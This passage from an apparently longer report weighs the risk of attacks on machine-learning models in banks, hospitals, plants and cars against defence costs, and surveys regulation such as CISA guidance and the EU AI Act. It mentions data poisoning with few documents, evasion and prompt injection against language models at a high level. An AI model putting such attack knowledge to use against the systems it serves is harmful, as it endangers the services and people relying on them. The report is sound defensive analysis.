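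Responsibility was often unclear. Different participants assigned it to the security programmer, the web developers, the IT department or the owner of the company. The banking manager had never worked on a project with the security team, which he said lived in a different world. People who collected data often did not know how the modellers would use it, and modellers did not know how the data had been collected or checked. This is a particular problem for poisoning, because the attack happens during collection but its effects appear only when the model is in use.

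Several engineers said they would look for a ready-made defence in the software libraries or cloud services they already used. The security analysts interviewed by Kumar and colleagues, by contrast, often assumed that popular libraries such as TensorFlow were already hardened against these attacks, and one organisation expected its cloud provider to supply robust models. Free tools for testing models existed at the time, but no participants in the study by Mink and colleagues knew of one.

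### Sound judgement or ignorance

The best evidence that engineers judge the risk well comes from *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed 271 practitioners about how they use AI and compared their answers with what researchers assume about the six most studied attacks. Researchers often assumed the attacker had information that is not frequently available in real settings. This supports the engineers who dismissed attacks because outsiders could not reach the data. But the survey also found that all of the assumed threat models apply somewhere in practice, so an engineer can't dismiss an attack without looking at the particular system.

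Practitioners may also understand their systems better than researchers do in one respect. Researchers usually attack a model on its own, while many of the people Bieringer and colleagues interviewed described a whole workflow, often with several models and a person checking the results. Some of these arrangements make attacks harder, although the engineers introduced them for other reasons. Three companies, for example, had people checking data or outputs but didn't think of this as a defence. Because nobody has recorded that such a check protects the model, a company may remove it to save money.

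There is also considerable evidence that many engineers don't know about the attacks. About a quarter of one sample and nearly half of another had never heard of an attack, so they cannot have ruled it out. Some of the engineers who had heard of evasion were wrong about what the attacker needs. In the survey by Boenisch and colleagues, how important people considered security was almost unrelated to how much they knew about it (the correlation was 0.07). However, that paper's title may make respondents sound more careless than they were. The person who had never thought about securing his models had quite a good reason, since he explained that they were mainly for research, not production.

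A literature review by Appel (2025), *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, also concludes that awareness is generally low. It relies on earlier studies, including Boenisch and colleagues', so it does not independently confirm their findings.

In the 139-person survey, the 40 people who said they knew about ML-specific attacks rated all the real ones as more relevant than other respondents did, but not the fake one. If unconcern came from sound knowledge, these 40 should have been no more worried than the others, so the result suggests that ignorance keeps concern down. However, they did not think an attack on their own systems was any more likely.

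This comparison has its own weakness, because people who already worry about attacks have more reason to read about them. Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals, some recruited at a cybersecurity conference, and found that a background in security was associated with concern, while a background in machine learning was not. With so few people, one different answer could change which results are statistically significant. The paper's text and table also contradict each other about the effect of a background in privacy. At most, the study slightly supports the idea that training in machine learning alone does not teach people to think about attackers.

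Many engineers also argue from experience. A participant in the study by Bieringer and colleagues worked on a product that let users upload images. He knew that people could try to abuse this, but he had not seen much of it, so he did not worry about poisoning. As with the public incident records, a quiet spell is reassuring only if someone would probably have noticed an attack. If p is the probability that someone attacked during the past year and d is the chance that the company would have noticed, then after a quiet year

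probability of an unnoticed attack = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose a company starts with a 20% estimate of the chance that it was attacked during a given year (the figures here are invented). If it would notice 80% of attacks, a year in which it notices none lowers that estimate to about 5%, but if it would notice only 5% of attacks, the estimate falls only to about 19%. None of the engineers Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored their models for attacks, so most of them were probably closer to the second case.

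Engineers' lack of concern seems reasonable when it rests on a specific fact about access, such as that the training data comes only from the company's own clinical studies. They are also probably right that phishing and stolen passwords currently cause more harm than attacks on models. Their lack of concern is much less reliable when outsiders can submit inputs or queries, as with payment checks, malware detectors and insurers' image models, because the interviews found the most mistakes in such cases.

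Nobody yet knows how many engineers are right about their own systems, because the interviewers in these studies recorded what people said and did not test anyone's model. A better study would ask engineers at a few hospitals or utilities which attacks they had ruled out and why, and then have a separate team try those attacks. The refusals from multinationals suggest that volunteers would be hard to find.

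## How to weigh the risk of attack against the benefit

Some of the engineers in the interviews rejected a less accurate but more secure model without estimating what an attack would cost. The usual way to make the comparison is to work out the expected loss, which is the probability of a bad event multiplied by its cost. Suppose an organisation has a probability p of suffering a successful attack on its model in a given year, and would lose L if it did. A defence lowers p by a fraction r. It costs C a year to run, and it makes the model slightly less accurate, which costs another A a year in ordinary errors. The defence pays if

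r · p · L > C + A

In an invented example, L is $20 million, p is 1%, r is 0.5, C is $150,000 and A is $100,000. The defence saves an average of 0.5 × 0.01 × $20 million = $100,000 a year but costs $250,000 a year, so it is not worth buying. It would break even if p were 2.5%, which is one successful attack every 40 years instead of every 100. If an attack cost $100 million, with p still at 1%, the defence would save $500,000 a year and be worth buying.

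A fallback reduces the loss L instead of the probability p. If a well-practised manual procedure costs $100,000 a year and cuts the loss by 80%, it saves $160,000 a year at the original figures. It therefore saves more than it costs, unlike the defence. Unlike a more robust model, it also helps when a server fails or a sensor breaks.

Each measure changes the value of the others. The fallback reduces a $100 million loss to $20 million, so the defence, which costs $250,000, again saves only $100,000. If staff would notice an attack in time to use the fallback, the defence isn't worth buying, but an engineer who assessed it before considering the fallback would buy it.

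Economists have also studied how much an organisation should spend on security in total. In Gordon and Loeb's 2002 model, each extra dollar lowers the probability of a breach by less than the one before. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) reports that, for the two types of curve they used to relate spending to breach probability, they found that the best level of spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. The expected loss in the example is $200,000 a year, so the ceiling is about $74,000. The fallback costs more than that and still saves money overall, because its costs and effects do not follow either curve. The 37% figure is therefore a useful warning against overspending on prevention, but it does not hold in every case.

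The best amount to spend on defending a model can also be zero. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) analyses a firm that decides how widely to use AI and how much to spend on defending it. The result depends on λθ, the size of the possible loss (λ) multiplied by the capability of the AI (θ). If λθ is 1 or less, AI-specific defence never earns back its cost. Above 1, the firm should spend √(λθ) − 1 for each unit of AI it deploys, which is one unit when λθ is 4 and two when it is 9. These units are abstract, so a hospital could not use the formula to set its budget, but the analysis shows that a firm can use less AI instead of spending more on defence.

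### The argument against robust models

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should not pay for robust models. Their calculation uses the share of a model's inputs that are attacks, not a yearly probability. Suppose an ordinary model is right 95% of the time on normal inputs, 1% of its inputs are attacks, and every attack succeeds. A robust model would be just as accurate on attacked inputs as on normal ones, but slightly less accurate overall. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is better only if its accuracy drops by less than

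95% × 1% = 0.95 percentage points

so it must be at least 94.05% accurate, even before the company has paid for the extra training.

No real model is as robust as this one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the robust model described earlier makes fewer errors than an ordinary one only if more than about 1.5% of inputs are attacks. Probably few services face that many attacks, although a spam filter or malware detector might.

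The assumption that all errors cost the same matters even more. Raff and colleagues reject it as unrealistic, because a borrower who gets a loan through an honest error may repay it, while a fraudster may move the money abroad. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error and a share u of inputs are attacks, their equation gives

largest affordable drop in accuracy = 0.95uk / (1 − u + uk)

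The robust model can lose up to 8.7 percentage points of accuracy and still be the better choice when k = 10 and u = 1%, but only about 0.01 points when k = 1 and u = 0.01%. Because the limit varies this much, a company that does not know k or u can justify almost any decision.

Raff and colleagues also say that robust training can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. This seems too high as a general figure, since the methods described earlier take about two to eight times as much.

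Another part of the argument is that attackers have easier options than fooling a model. Someone who wants to change a patient's diagnosis could alter the medical record more easily than the scan, and malware authors can hide their code with cheap tools that need no machine learning. Attackers also do much worse when they have only partial knowledge of a model. In one set of experiments that Raff and colleagues cite, such attackers succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge.

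Raff and colleagues consider evasion by outsiders realistic, but think a company can often prevent it more cheaply without a robust model. It can require users to register, add simple rules written by people, or retrain the model regularly so that prepared attacks stop working. They argue that in the Shanghai tax fraud, officials could have asked for fingerprints, or registered people in person and given them cryptographic keys. They see more need for robust training in Cylance's malware detector, because anyone could take the product apart.

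They also recommend auditing a random sample of predictions to help estimate u. If auditors examine 3,000 predictions and find no attacks, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of inputs are attacks. But a model that makes a million predictions a year could still face almost 1,000 attacks. The method also depends on auditors recognising attacks, which would be hard with a convincingly forged scan.

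Raff and colleagues' judgement that poisoning is unlikely looks less secure. When they first published their argument in 2023, they put the probability close to zero, partly because an attacker who has to change a lot of data could do more harm in other ways. Later experiments with about 250 poisoned documents suggest that some attackers need to change very little data.

The paper's title is also broader than its conclusion, which is about the average company. Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments and their suppliers, for organisations such as banks where a successful attack would be very profitable, and for companies whose models many customers build on. They recommend that these organisations assess each model, make the riskiest ones more robust, and change the surrounding procedures. The exceptions cover much of mission-critical use, including armed forces, publicly owned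 utilities and the vendors of hospital record systems. They do not include hospitals, because ransomware currently offers criminals more money for less effort. Raff and colleagues expect attacks on models to become more attractive as companies fix their other weaknesses, so they advise even ordinary companies to plan for robustness in the long term.

### Why essential services are harder to assess

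The first difficulty is that nobody knows p, the yearly probability of an attack. At the 95% confidence level, a waterworks that has gone ten years without an attack cannot rule out a probability as high as 26%. It would need about 118 years without an attack to lower that limit to 2.5%, where the defence in the example breaks even, and this assumes it would have noticed every attack. Engineers can still use the formula to calculate the break-even probability, then judge whether the true value could plausibly be higher. The fallback breaks even at about 0.6%, so engineers can be much less certain about p and still justify it.

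The probability also changes when attackers respond to the defences. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) studies a game in which the defender invests first and the attacker then decides how much effort to make. In one simulation with cheap attacks, letting the defender pay for faster repair as well as prevention, rather than fixing the repair speed, cut the expected time under attack from 0.79 to 0.30 and the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10, in the model's own units. Faster repair can also reduce the number of attacks, because attackers have less to gain. If real attackers behave this way, the simple formula undervalues fallbacks, because it holds p fixed when a fallback is added. A quick recovery may well deter a criminal who wants a ransom, but it may not deter a saboteur who needs only an hour of disruption.

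When many sites share a model, one attack can make it fail at all of them at once. Suppose 50 hospitals use one vendor's model, and the original figures apply to each of them. No hospital would buy the defence alone, because it would spend $250,000 to save $100,000. If the vendor defends the model once for everybody, the running cost is $150,000 in total, but each hospital still loses $100,000 through lower accuracy. The total cost is $5.15 million and the total saving is $5 million, so the defence almost breaks even. Simultaneous failure can also raise the loss at each hospital, because it cannot send patients to a neighbour with the same problem. If the loss per hospital rises from $20 million to $30 million, the total saving rises to $7.5 million, which is more than the defence costs.

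**Losses to outsiders.** If a payment system fails, shops lose sales and customers cannot buy food or fuel, but the bank may compensate few of them. Suppose an attack costs a bank $20 million and everyone else $80 million. The bank would reject the defence in the example if it counted only its own loss, but the defence would be worth buying if it counted the full $100 million. An engineer can avoid overlooking the other losses by writing down who bears each part of L, even if the bank's managers then decide to count only the bank's share.

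Expected loss can understate the risk of a rare disaster. A 20% chance of losing $1 million and a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $2 billion both have an expected loss of $200,000, but a company can absorb the first loss out of its yearly budget, while the second could put it out of business. The disaster may even look like the smaller risk to the company. If it is worth $500 million, it cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss from the disaster is only $50,000, and other people bear the rest. Expected loss also requires a price for deaths and injuries. Governments set such prices for road safety and medicine, but a single average doesn't distinguish scattered accidents from one that overwhelms every hospital in a city.

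### A business case without an attack

CISA and its partner agencies include a fictional business case in their guidance on AI in operational technology. A company wants a model that predicts failures of an industrial generator 30 days in advance. It hopes to reduce downtime by 25%, cut maintenance costs by 15% and improve overall equipment effectiveness by 10%. The only risk listed is that wrong predictions could lead the company to replace equipment too early. The case requires the company to protect its data in transit and in storage, and to log any access or changes, but it does not estimate what an attack would cost.

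Suppose, again with invented figures, that downtime costs the company $2 million a year and maintenance costs $1 million. The model would then save $500,000 on downtime and $150,000 on maintenance. The company should probably not add the gain in equipment effectiveness, because that measure normally includes downtime and adding it would count the same benefit twice. If the model costs $300,000 a year to run, the net benefit is $350,000 a year.

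Now suppose that an intruder falsifies the sensor readings so that a worn part looks healthy, and the generator breaks at a cost of $10 million. If the yearly probability of this is 1%, the expected loss is $100,000 and the net benefit falls to $250,000. The model remains worth buying unless the probability exceeds 3.5%.

The attack therefore leaves the decision to buy unchanged but changes what the company should buy with the model. The original case includes only the cost of replacing a good part, while the attack adds the much larger cost of keeping a bad one. The attack also exposes a gap in the data requirements, because encryption and access logs make stored readings harder to alter but do not help if the sensor itself sends a false value.

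The company could also keep some of its scheduled inspections. If these cost $50,000 a year, they use up a third of the saving on maintenance. If they find 80% of the faults that an intruder had hidden, they reduce the expected loss by $80,000, so they are worth keeping. A company that looked only at its target of cutting maintenance costs by 15% might cancel them.

### Methods that avoid estimating a probability

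The car industry often rates how difficult an attack would be instead of estimating how often it will happen. Under the vehicle security standard ISO/SAE 21434, engineers rate the impact of an attack on safety, finances, operations and privacy, from negligible to severe. They also rate its feasibility and combine the two ratings in a formula or a table, as *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains. They can rate feasibility by scoring the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment the attacker needs. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) scores each step of an attack this way and uses the hardest step's score for the whole attack.

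Engineers can investigate these factors even when they have no record of past attacks, but the ratings can depend heavily on the scoring method. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, found that two of the standard's three example methods automatically rate any attack that requires physical access as "very low" in feasibility. The third can give the same attack any of the four ratings, depending on what the engineer assumes about the attacker. Their paper is about hardware, but the problem could be worse for machine learning. A method that treats remote attacks as the most feasible would underrate an attack by a dishonest employee who labels the training data, because that employee already has the access an outsider would need.

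*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) presents a rating method designed specifically for attacks on models. The system's owner answers a questionnaire about what a particular attacker could reach and how serious each kind of harm would be. A program combines the answers with success rates from published experiments and gives each attack a score from 0 to 10. The researchers tested the method on six real systems, including an e-mail malware classifier and a traffic controller for mobile networks. For a model that ranks product reviews, the highest score, 5.98, went to an attacker who repeatedly rewrites a review and checks where it appears.

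The people who ran the systems generally agreed with the rankings, and three experts gave the overall accuracy an average rating of 9 out of 10. This is fairly weak evidence, because the experts saw the program's answers before giving their opinions and nobody tested the rankings against real attacks. The published success rates may also be too high for finished products, as they were for the traffic-sign stickers. The scores don't include any amounts of money or estimate how often people attempt each attack, so they can help an engineer decide which attack to examine first, but not how much to spend on stopping it.

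Using the scores to measure the benefit of a defence is riskier. After adding adversarial training to the review model, the researchers multiplied the old score of 5.98 by the attack's new success rate of 30% to get 1.80. But the old score already included the old success rate. If that rate was 60%, the defence only halved the attacker's chances, and the score should have fallen to about 3.

*Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) scores an organisation's safeguards and compares them with the value of what they protect. It assumes that the cost of a safeguard rises steeply at first, levels off, and rises steeply again near perfection. On this curve, implementing a safeguard to 70% of its full standard costs about 53% as much as implementing it fully. In a worked example with three safeguards, the most efficient choice is to implement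 them to 80%, 70% and 70% instead of perfecting one. The percentages mean little because the curve is assumed, but the advice to implement several safeguards fairly well is consistent with the broken defences and untested fallbacks described earlier.

**Worst-case limits.** Engineers can also assume that an attack will succeed and limit the damage it can do. At the waterworks, they would assume that the attacker fully controls the dosing model, then set the pump's limits so that no command could make the water dangerous before the separate sensor raised an alarm. They could do this without knowing p. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) develops a mathematical version of this approach for attacks on a finished model. Its risk estimates hold for any attack the engineer has specified, but the risk from an attack the engineer did not think of can still exceed them. Worst-case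 reasoning also sets no limit on spending, since an engineer can always imagine a stronger attacker, so it works best when a cheap physical limit rules out the harm.

**Staged deployment.** CISA and its partners advise operators to start on test equipment, then move to realistic systems that are not in production, and only then try the model in the plant. A company with 50 plants could then start with one, which would limit the loss from an attack on the model to a fiftieth of what it might be if all 50 used it. The company could also let the model inform operators for a year before allowing it to act. Such a trial reveals ordinary errors well, but a year without incidents is weak evidence that the model can withstand attacks, because attackers may wait until it controls something valuable. The company would therefore need to hire people to attack the model during the trial.

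### Comparison with the system being replaced

An organisation can avoid attacks on a model by not using one, and CISA and its partners advise operators to check first whether an established technology would meet their needs. But the older system also makes mistakes, and people can attack it by ordinary means, so a fair comparison includes the losses from both systems.

Suppose ordinary errors in a company's existing system cost $500,000 a year, and a model would reduce this to $300,000. The table adds the risk of an attack on the model, using the defence and the fallback from the first example. The figures are invented, and each is a total yearly cost.

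| Option | If an attack costs $20 million | If an attack costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the existing system | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Use the model alone | $500,000 | $1,300,000 |
| Add the defence | $650,000 | $1,050,000 |
| Add the fallback | $440,000 | $600,000 |
| Add both | $670,000 | $750,000 |

The best choice is the model with the fallback if an attack costs $20 million, but the existing system if it costs $100 million. At $100 million, the defence pays for itself if the company has already decided to use the model without a fallback, since it lowers the total from $1.3 million to $1.05 million, but the company would still be better off without the model. An engineer who asks only whether a defence is worth its price can therefore miss the more important decision of whether to use the model at all.

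A large measured benefit can justify accepting some risk of attack. At the crash rates in the insurance institute's study, an attacker would have to cause about 139 additional crashes over 50 million miles to cancel the advantage of Waymo's driverless cars over human drivers, if all crashes were equally serious. A deliberate attack would probably cause worse crashes than usual, so fewer would be needed, but the estimate gives the company and its regulators a definite figure to consider. By contrast, the benefit of Epic's original sepsis model was so small that even a slight risk of attack could have outweighed it.

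## What regulators and security agencies require

An engineer who weighs the price of a defence against the loss it would prevent may decide to buy nothing. A binding rule limits that choice and can also address losses to people outside the organisation. For example, a bank required to keep a fallback must pay for it even if its customers would bear most of the losses from an outage.

The consequences of not following a rule depend on its legal force. Breaking a binding law can bring a fine or keep a product off the market. A supervisor will not usually fine a bank just for departing from a supervisory expectation, but can ask the bank to justify itself and make changes. Organisations can ignore voluntary advice without penalty, though an insurer or a court may later ask why.

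### Advice for industrial plants

The joint guidance on AI in OT, which CISA and its partner agencies published on 3 December 2025, is voluntary. It is the source of the plant-level map and the generator example described earlier, and it has four principles:

1. Understand AI. Operators should know how the supplier built the system and train staff to check its outputs and work without it.
2. Consider whether and how to use AI in the plant. Operators should ask suppliers to disclose any AI inside their equipment and to let the operator switch it off.
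3. Set up governance and testing. Operators should make clear who is responsible for the model and include it in their regular security audits.
4. Build in oversight and failsafe mechanisms. Operators should log the model's inputs and outputs and plan how to respond if someone attacks it.

In its press release on the guidance, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) advises operators to adopt AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.

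The agencies want every process that uses AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should decide in advance when to switch, for example when the model's outputs fall below a performance or safety threshold. An attacker who keeps the outputs plausible would not trigger such a threshold, so the advice to compare outputs with other sensors, or with what staff can see and hear, is at least as important. The agencies warn that staff can lose their manual skills, but they do not say how long a plant should be able to run by hand. A plant with the recommended fallback could still be unable to run by hand for the 48 hours in the SANS survey.

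The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. They do not rule it out, and their examples include small models inside local controllers. Where a model changes the control logic, they suggest safety thresholds, readings from other sensors, or points at which a person has to step in. They expect human review to keep operators in practice and to catch errors, though the experiments on automation bias suggest it will catch fewer errors than the agencies hope.

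The agencies prefer that a machine inside the plant push readings out to an external model, ideally over a one-way link, so that the model has no persistent route in. If a maintenance model on a supplier's servers fetches the readings instead, it needs a standing connection into the plant network, and an intruder who takes over the supplier's server can use that connection too. Pushing readings out suits only models that inform or recommend, because a model that sends commands needs some path back to the equipment.

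The agencies are firmest about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT). They cite reliability, because a language model can invent a plausible but false answer. They list prompt injection separately as a security risk, but it also strengthens the case, because an attacker could use it to choose the false answer.

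On 8 October 2026 the NSA published further guidance on OT, *Hardening Department of War Critical Operational Technology Environments with Zero Trust Principles*. Zero trust means assuming that an intruder may already be inside the network and continuously checking users, devices and communications. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology*, the document is mainly for operators of national security systems and of military and defence contractors' networks, and the NSA's announcement set no deadline. ExecutiveGov also reports an NSA warning that adding AI to OT creates new attack surfaces.

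The Pentagon already had a more detailed list for its own plants and equipment. MeriTalk's *DOD Issues Zero Trust OT Guidance* describes this November 2025 document, which lists 105 activities and outcomes and sets 84 of them as the minimum target.

Zero trust lowers a, the share of attackers who gain access, in the estimate of harmful events, N × a × s × h. It should make the attacks on water plants harder, because those attacks require control of several sensor signals. It would not stop someone who holds a heat source against a genuine temperature sensor, because the sensor would still pass every identity check.

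### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding and entered into force in August 2024. Companies that break its rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. *Article 15* of the Act requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, they must also include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the model. The article lists poisoning of training data, poisoning of pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

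Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested, so a provider has to test something. Neither Article 13 nor Article 15 fixes the method or a passing score, and Article 15 does not prescribe a test under attack. Under Article 15, a provider "may" use backup or fail-safe plans but does not have to. Article 14 requires that people be able to stop the system. At a waterworks, that would let the operator turn off the dosing model, but it would not ensure that anyone could then dose by hand.

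Article 15 is also unclear about attacks by authorised users. It requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", but a dermatologist who submits altered photographs is an authorised user, and so is an employee who sabotages the labels. The list of attacks that follows does not specify who carries them out, so it probably covers both cases, though a provider could argue otherwise.

These duties do not apply to several mission-critical uses. The Act treats credit scoring as high-risk but exempts fraud detection, so it does not cover models used to approve or decline card payments. It also exempts military systems. In power and water supply, it covers only safety components.

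The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, narrowed the definition of a safety component. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a system that only assists users or optimises performance does not automatically count as a safety component if its failure creates no risk to health or safety. The dosing model would probably still count, because a wrong dose can make people ill. A model that forecasts electricity demand might not, although a false forecast could contribute to a blackout.

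The same regulation postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, including Article 15. They now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The National Law Review lists credit assessment and critical infrastructure among the uses of these systems. For AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

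Cars, aircraft and machinery will get similar requirements through their own legislation. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery rules and take the AI Act's requirements into account in new aviation rules.

If a product meets the cybersecurity requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on digital products, the European Union also treats it as meeting those of Article 15, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration covers the Article 15 requirements. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but how much it helps model security will depend on whether assessors look for evasion and poisoning or only for ordinary software flaws.

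### Medical devices, banks, cars and weapons

Since March 2023, US law has required makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet to submit a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance, revised in June 2025, is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from it has to persuade the agency that its own approach is adequate. The guidance recommends a threat model and penetration tests, in which testers try to break into the device. Testers could do this thoroughly without checking whether an altered scan fools a model. The FDA's separate January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices asks manufacturers to consider poisoning, evasion and model stealing.

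Manufacturers must report to the FDA when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. An attack that made a device miss a tumour would have to be reported, but only if somebody realised that the device had failed.

The main document on models for British banks is a supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises them. It took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. These banks should keep an inventory of their models, have people independent of the developers validate them, and restrict or adjust models that perform badly. The statement does not include testing models under attack. A validator could follow it by checking a fraud model against last year's payments, which would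 mostly measure the model's accuracy on inputs that no one had manipulated to fool it.

Separate, binding rules on resilience fill part of this gap. British banks had until March 2025 to show that they could keep disruption to important services within a maximum tolerable level. The rules apply whatever the cause of the disruption, so a bank whose card payments depend on a fraud model needs to know what it would do without the model. Banks must also tell their regulators about anything the regulators would reasonably expect to be told, which would include a serious attack.

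UN Regulation 155 sets binding security rules for cars in the EU, Japan and some other countries. The EU has applied it to new types of car since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. A manufacturer must assess the risks, test whether its security measures work, and report to the approval authority at least once a year on what its monitoring has found, including new attacks. The regulation's list of threats concentrates on attacks such as forged messages and corrupted software updates, but manufacturers must also consider other relevant risks. These could include stickers on traffic signs, although the regulation does not set a test for them. The regulation does not apply in the US, where Waymo operates.

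The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons comes closest to requiring tests that use an adaptive attack. The January 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 calls for realistic tests and requires weapons to work as expected against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement as its operators intended, it must stop or ask for further instructions. The directive binds the department's own staff, but outsiders cannot easily check whether they comply. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review of a new weapon when the military need is urgent. The directive probably does not cover software that only recommends targets to an analyst.

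| Instrument | Legal force | Test under attack | Fallback | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance on AI in OT | Voluntary | Recommended | Recommended | Voluntary sharing |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding, but not yet in application | Measures against attacks required, test not specified | Optional | Required for serious incidents, under another article |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Non-binding guidance on a binding law | Penetration tests recommended; attacks on models only in the draft | Design for recovery recommended | Required for serious harm and some malfunctions |
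| British supervisory statement on models | Supervisory expectation | No | Covered by separate binding rules | Required under general rules |
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding where adopted | Tests of security measures required, attacks on models not named | No | Required at least yearly |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | Binding inside the department | Required, without a set method | Weapon must stop or ask | No public reporting |

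The reporting duties are unlikely to fill the gaps in the incident records soon, because most apply only after visible harm. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a provider will generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, or two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. A borrower who fools a credit model probably causes no harm of this kind, and the bank may never discover the deception.

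### Whether the rules should be more specific

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) argues that Article 15 of the EU AI Act is too vague to put into practice easily. One problem is that the Act uses "robustness" for resistance to accidental problems and "cybersecurity" for resistance to deliberate ones, while an older EU law uses "cybersecurity" for both. A certificate under the older law can count as evidence of compliance with the AI Act, so it is unclear which meaning applies.

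The Act also regulates whole systems, while most researchers test only models. The phishing detector that sends uncertain pages to analysts might fail a test of the model but pass one that includes the analysts. Nolte and colleagues add that Article 15 does not explain what part accuracy should play in measuring robustness and cybersecurity. The Act does not define "lifecycle" or "consistent" performance either, so an engineer who retrains a fraud model every month cannot tell whether to repeat the attack tests every month too.

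These gaps could change the result of an assessment. The provider of an ordinary image classifier could add a little random noise to the test images, find that accuracy hardly fell, and call the model robust. An assessor who used the RobustBench attacks would conclude the opposite, and Article 15 does not specify which test is the right one.

The case against detailed rules is that they would soon be out of date. If lawmakers in early 2017 had required companies to install one of the published detectors of adversarial examples, the companies would have been left with a defence that researchers broke the same year. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act does not name prompt injection, which was not yet widely known when the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, but its general phrase about inputs designed to make a model err probably covers it. If the rules set a fixed passing score, manufacturers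 would train their models against the attack used in the official test and might remain vulnerable to others. The same limit also could not suit both photographs and card payments.

The EU keeps the law general and leaves the details to technical standards, which are easier to revise. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply with the law. The people who write the standards therefore have a lot of influence, and they traditionally include representatives of the companies that will have to meet them. The Commission asked for the standards by 30 April 2025, but they were late, and in July 2026 the EU cited the delay as one reason for changing the Act. White & Case reports that many of the standards and guidelines are still unfinished, so for now engineers have to choose their own tests.

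A rule that specified a procedure, without naming a technique or a score, would not become obsolete when someone invented a new attack. It could require the provider to publish its threat model, have a separate team attack the system with full knowledge of its defences, and report the result beside the system's accuracy when it is not under attack. For essential services, it could also require operators to switch the model off for a set period each year and show that the service keeps running.

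Both would cost money, however, and small utilities might struggle to pay. According to The IT Nerd, the OT Cyber Coalition calls for stronger secure-design requirements and more funding for operators with few resources in its November 2026 report. The coalition's members include companies that sell OT security, so they would benefit from both measures.
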